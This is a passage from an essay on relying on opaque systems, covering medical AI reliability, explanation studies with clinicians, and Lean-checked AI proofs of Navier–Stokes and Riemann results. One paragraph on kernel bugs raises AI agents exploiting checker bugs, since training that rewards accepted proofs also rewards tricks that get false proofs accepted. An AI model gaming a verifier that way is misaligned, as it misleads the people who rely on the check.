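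The comparison with drugs has limits too. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) notes that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, but people decide how an algorithm works and could have built it differently.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

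Evidence that something works can justify using it, but this principle does not specify what kind of evidence is enough for an algorithm. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor using a system that calculates chemotherapy doses would need good evidence that it usually gets the dose right, but she would not need to follow the calculation.

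Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with data from experiments.
- **Robustness.** They check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some simplification in it.
- **Past use.** They look at how well the system and the methods behind it have worked before.
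- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results.

They also argue that explaining an opaque system only moves the problem. Suppose a second program produces a readable account of how the first one recognises skin cancer. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. If she asks for a third program to explain the second, she will need a reason to believe that one too.

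This argument works against explanations added afterwards but is much weaker against an additive model, which calculates the risk from the same curves it plots. Véliz and colleagues also found Durán and Jongsma unclear about whether their account requires transparency, since they say at one point that it does not and at another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma describe reliabilism as a genuine alternative that does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm.

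A justified belief in a medical prediction is not enough to justify a treatment. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction and are trying to be safe. Choosing between the two approaches requires judging which risk is worse, and the parents may have views on that too.

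### When the patients or the hospital change

The most serious objection to relying on a track record is that it comes from particular patients at a particular time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that assesses how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so the algorithm is rightly more likely to diagnose severe cancer when a scan from that area is unclear. Five years after the algorithm was tested, the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps diagnosing severe cancer there.

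The hospital might not notice that it is overtreating patients. If surgeons remove a tumour that would never have become dangerous, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that such overtreatment cannot be detected with the four indicators, only with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

A change of hospital can have the same effect. Korot and colleagues' network correctly distinguished men from women in 86.5 per cent of photographs from its original source, but in only 78.6 per cent of photographs from elsewhere. Accuracy can also fall when patients who were rare in the original tests become more common. For example, a system might be right about 97 per cent of patients without a certain implant but wrong about everyone who has it. Where 2 per cent of patients have the implant, the system's overall accuracy is 95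 per cent. In a specialist clinic where 40 per cent have it, the same system's accuracy is 58 per cent.

Durán and Jongsma had already accepted that reliability varies between institutions. They give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advises on cancer treatment, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. In their response they add that their list of indicators could be extended, for instance with a measure of the uncertainty of each result. They do not say directly how a doctor should detect that a system is no longer reliable.

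Reliabilists can answer this objection by narrowing their claim to say that a track record justifies belief only about patients like those in the record, treated in the same way, and only while someone keeps checking the predictions. But a hospital with an opaque system may not know which similarities between patients matter. Staff who can read the rule about the factory's postcode know that they have to revise it when the factory closes. If the system is a network that has learned a patchwork of regularities, as some of the networks that predicted orbits did, staff may discover that it needs revising only after a run of bad results. They also cannot check its diagnoses step by step, as a program can check a formal proof.

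### Explaining one patient's prediction

As a compromise, many developers keep the opaque model and supply an explanation with each prediction. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, a news report on an article by Babic and colleagues, explains that this differs from using a readable model because the explanation comes from a simpler function that imitates the opaque model, which still makes the decisions.

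Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors what they hope for when deciding about an individual patient. For example, suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia and a heat map highlights the lower left lung. The system may have detected fluid there, or it may have reacted to the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it detected fluid. If the map highlights the wrong place, she cannot tell whether the system or the map is at fault.

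*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's reasoning. An approximation may still give doctors a working idea of how the system behaves, make doctor and system more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends such explanations against the critics. Experiments can test whether explanations improve this joint accuracy, and the most important cases to test are those where the system is wrong.

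### Experiments with clinicians

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published such an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a normal AI system for some cases and from a faulty one for others. The researchers had made the faulty system rely on irrelevant characteristics such as the patient's age. Some clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

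| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Normal system | +2.9 |
| Normal system with explanations | +4.4 |
| Faulty system | −11.3 |
| Faulty system with explanations | −9.1 |

The faulty system did far more harm than the normal one did good. Explanations reduced the harm by about two points, which could easily have been due to chance, even though the heat maps for the faulty system highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the illness. The clinicians were answering an online survey and may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. The result also applies only to heat maps, one of several kinds of explanation.

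*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the researchers tested them only on cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Explanations that just made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI would have produced the same improvement, and they would have made clinicians less accurate when the AI was wrong.

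The most thorough recent survey of this research is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026). They searched five databases up to November 2025 and found only 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. They read another 90 articles in full but rejected them because no health professional had judged the explanations. Only 12 of the 51 studies appeared in journals mainly for practising clinicians, so the people who would use the explanations are unlikely to see most of the evidence about them.

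Some kinds of explanation may help clinicians more than others. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues report that in several studies clinicians did better when a system showed them similar past cases or used medical concepts they knew. Heat maps and other methods that mark the important parts of an image more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effects on decisions were less clear. This is worrying, because a doctor who thinks more highly of a system but is no better at judging it is less likely to question its mistakes. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile", and they treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Another review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026), notes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the explanations are presented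 and interpreted.

Véliz and colleagues raised the problem of people trusting automated systems too much, and asked whether transparency might protect against this. So far, explanations seem to give little protection at the bedside, but they may be more useful to someone who checks the system as a whole. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. A clinician in Jabbour's experiment saw only a handful of patients and had little chance of noticing that age was driving the diagnoses, whereas an auditor with several thousand predictions could quickly see this by sorting them by age.

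## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

An auditor who sorts thousands of diagnoses by age may find a fault in a system, but a doctor still cannot check the one diagnosis in front of her. For some problems, people can check each answer separately. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a good deal of trial and error, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer, however unreliable the person or program that found them.

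Proof assistants can do this kind of checking for mathematical proofs. In autumn 2026, AI companies used one called Lean to support claims about some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the checking by applying a short list of logical rules. Take the claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines addition with two rules:

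n + 0 = n

n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

The first rule covers n + 0 but not 0 + n, so the claim needs a proof. The usual proof shows that the claim is true for 0, and that whenever it is true for a number k, it is also true for k + 1.

| Part of the proof | What the kernel checks |
|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | This is the first rule with n = 0 |
| If 0 + k = k, then 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 | The first equals sign uses the second rule, and the next one uses the assumption |
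| So 0 + n = n for every n | Both parts that this conclusion needs are present |

If the author left out the second row, or ended it with k instead of k + 1, the kernel would reject the proof. Longer proofs work the same way but build on theorems that the kernel has already checked, many from a shared library called Mathlib.

People rarely write every step themselves. They use programs that search for the steps, or they ask a language model to write the proof. The kernel checks whatever these tools produce, so the tools do not have to be reliable. A mathematician who trusts the kernel therefore does not need to know how a model found its proof.

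The kernel could have a bug. One commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post about Lean's history on the blog Computational Complexity, had gathered that such bugs are so rare that they appear only in examples designed to exploit them. Another thought that a swarm of AI agents might find a way to exploit one. The worry is reasonable, since training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards tricks that get false proofs accepted. The best protection is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people.

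Until recently, this kind of certainty took more work than most mathematicians could put in. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls that writing formal proofs used to be extremely tedious. One reader of the Computational Complexity post estimated that some formal proofs about Turing machines, a simple model of a computer, were around 1,000 times as long as the human versions. AI systems can now write most of that text.

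### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the claim that n − 1 + 1 = n is false when n = 0.

| n | n − 1 in Lean | n − 1 + 1 in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

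The claim fails for n = 0. An author who tries to prove it will get stuck, notice the problem and add the condition that n is greater than 0.

The same convention can also make a false claim provable, which is harder to notice. Suppose someone defines the error of an estimate as the estimate minus the true value, using natural numbers. Every estimate that is too low then has an error of zero, so Lean would accept a proof that a method that always answers 0 never makes an error. Each step would be valid, but the theorem would not mean what a reader would think it means.

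People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls this the crucial part of verification that humans must still do. It usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a flow can break down. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate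 it into Lean and verify it.

A proof of any one of four statements settles the official problem, so it matters which statement is proved. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some flow breaks down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and reports a proof of C and D. In that proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force, which a reader of the headlines could easily miss.

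Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Hardly anyone had worked through the 166-page manuscript, which several mathematicians called virtually unreadable. They believed the result because the Lean code had compiled.

Part of the strategy was already known. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, each a smooth flow. The combined force in their version was not smooth enough to meet the official conditions, and according to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to make it smooth.

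Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same step, partly with OpenAI's models. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI learned of their approach. OpenAI denies seeing their work or accessing any user's data to solve the problem. Lean cannot settle this dispute because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a similar, earlier complaint about ten results that OpenAI published in August, each with a formal proof. Scientific American reported experts' view that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

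### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without Lean versions could contain errors.

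OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, but a later Infobae report credits outside experts.

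A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told reporters that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had been verified in Lean. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority that had no Lean version.

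Checking those takes specialists' time. In February, OpenAI had written up its attempts at ten research problems in ordinary mathematical prose, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check.

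Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures don't affect the validity of a proof that Lean has checked, but they matter a great deal for an unchecked proof, because a reader has to judge it partly by how often the model is right. Doctors rely on the same kind of track record when they use an opaque diagnostic system. OpenAI has released only part of the model's record.

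### Seventeen million lines

In November Alpöge announced a proof of an even more famous conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which this sum is not finite. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. These other points determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that they all have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on one line.

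Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day later. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes a separate check that Sutherland published. Between them, the checkers looked for several faults that could have made the proof worthless.

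| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The code proves an easier statement | Two comparison programs matched the statement with Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis |
| The author has added an unproved assumption | Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Other kernels, including one written in the language Rust, also accepted the proof |
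| The files contain code that interferes with the check | Checkers used an inert export, which cannot run any code |

Two of the other checkers also have formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

In a few lines, Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires it to have some value, much as it requires an answer for 0 − 1 in the natural numbers. A mathematician can read these lines, and the definition of the zeta function behind them, without looking at the 17 million lines of proof.

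The check was strikingly fast. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians, by contrast, are still working through a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider a prize.

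Alpöge does not claim to understand the whole argument. He wrote that he was presenting it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Every step of the proof is written out, unlike the features that reveal a patient's sex to a retinal network, which are hidden in the network's weights. But the proof has far too many steps for a person to follow.

### What a proof is for

Mathematicians began arguing about such proofs in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases and had a computer check them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a mathematician should be able to survey a proof from beginning to end, which nobody could do with this one. People believed the theorem partly because they trusted that the computer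 had worked properly, so he concluded that it rested on a kind of experiment.

The same difficulty arose with the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on enormous computer calculations. After years of work, the referees were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all of them. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade producing a formal proof, completed in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already produced one for the four-colour theorem.

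Formal proofs resolve much of Tymoczko's worry about reliability. Anyone who accepts them still relies on programs and machines working properly, but can recheck the proofs with a different kernel on a different computer.

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, raised a different concern in 1994. He argued that mathematicians prove theorems to advance human understanding, so a correct answer is only part of what they want. He drew on his own work on foliations, which divide a space into thin layers. He had proved so many theorems about them so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. He came to think he had given his colleagues answers when they wanted to understand the subject and work on it themselves.

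Many of the comments on the proofs of 2026 repeat Thurston's point. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster was just as critical of a proof from his own side, calling the first language-model proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

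This kind of understanding also has practical value. One reader of the Computational Complexity post asked whether Grigori Perelman, who solved an earlier Millennium problem, had advanced science or merely solved a problem. Another answered that Perelman's techniques had since been useful elsewhere. Mathematicians can reuse a method only if they can identify it. The 17 million lines of Lean may contain a method that would solve other problems, but the kernel's check doesn't show where it is.

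Other mathematicians are more hopeful. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the October release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Experts have also begun to explain some of the machine-written proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they have explained the proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, one that confines the zeros of the zeta function to a strip instead of a line. It helped that, according to kwnorton in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the work drew on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed, and a person had edited one of the two manuscripts for readability. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has also drafted an explanation of the mathematics in Alpöge's proof.

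### Where checking can replace understanding the system

A user can rely on a checked proof from a system that nobody understands because there is an exact statement of what counts as a correct answer, the checker is much simpler than the system, and the check is easy enough to run on every answer. Translation and diagnosis meet all three conditions much less well.

| Output | Exact statement | Simpler checker | Cheap check |
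|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, a kernel | Yes |
| Translation | No | No | Only with a bilingual reader at hand |
| Diagnosis | Often | Sometimes, such as a laboratory test | Rarely |

Nobody has an exact definition of "means the same as" that a program could apply to a French sentence and an English one. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition relies on an imaginary mermaid, so it can't be used to check a real translation. A bilingual reader can judge one, but a person's knowledge of two languages is not a simple checker, and checking every sentence carefully may take nearly as long as translating it. Translating the text back and comparing it with the original is quick and exact, but it tests whether the original text is recovered, not whether the translation means the same thing. A system that swaps the compass points in both directions passes this test, just as the method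 that always answers 0 can be proved accurate when the error is badly defined.

Diagnosis comes closer, because a question such as "does this patient have pneumonia?" usually has a definite answer. A test can sometimes provide it, but the test may be slow, expensive or dangerous, and a hospital that gave it to every patient would have little use for the prediction. A forecast that a patient will die is even harder to check, because the outcome is known too late to help and treatment can change it, as it did for the asthma patients.

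Some medical tasks do meet the conditions. If a program calculates a chemotherapy dose from a published formula, a pharmacist can repeat the calculation in a minute without knowing anything about the program. Repeating the calculation does not show whether the formula suits the patient, or whether the patient should have chemotherapy at all.
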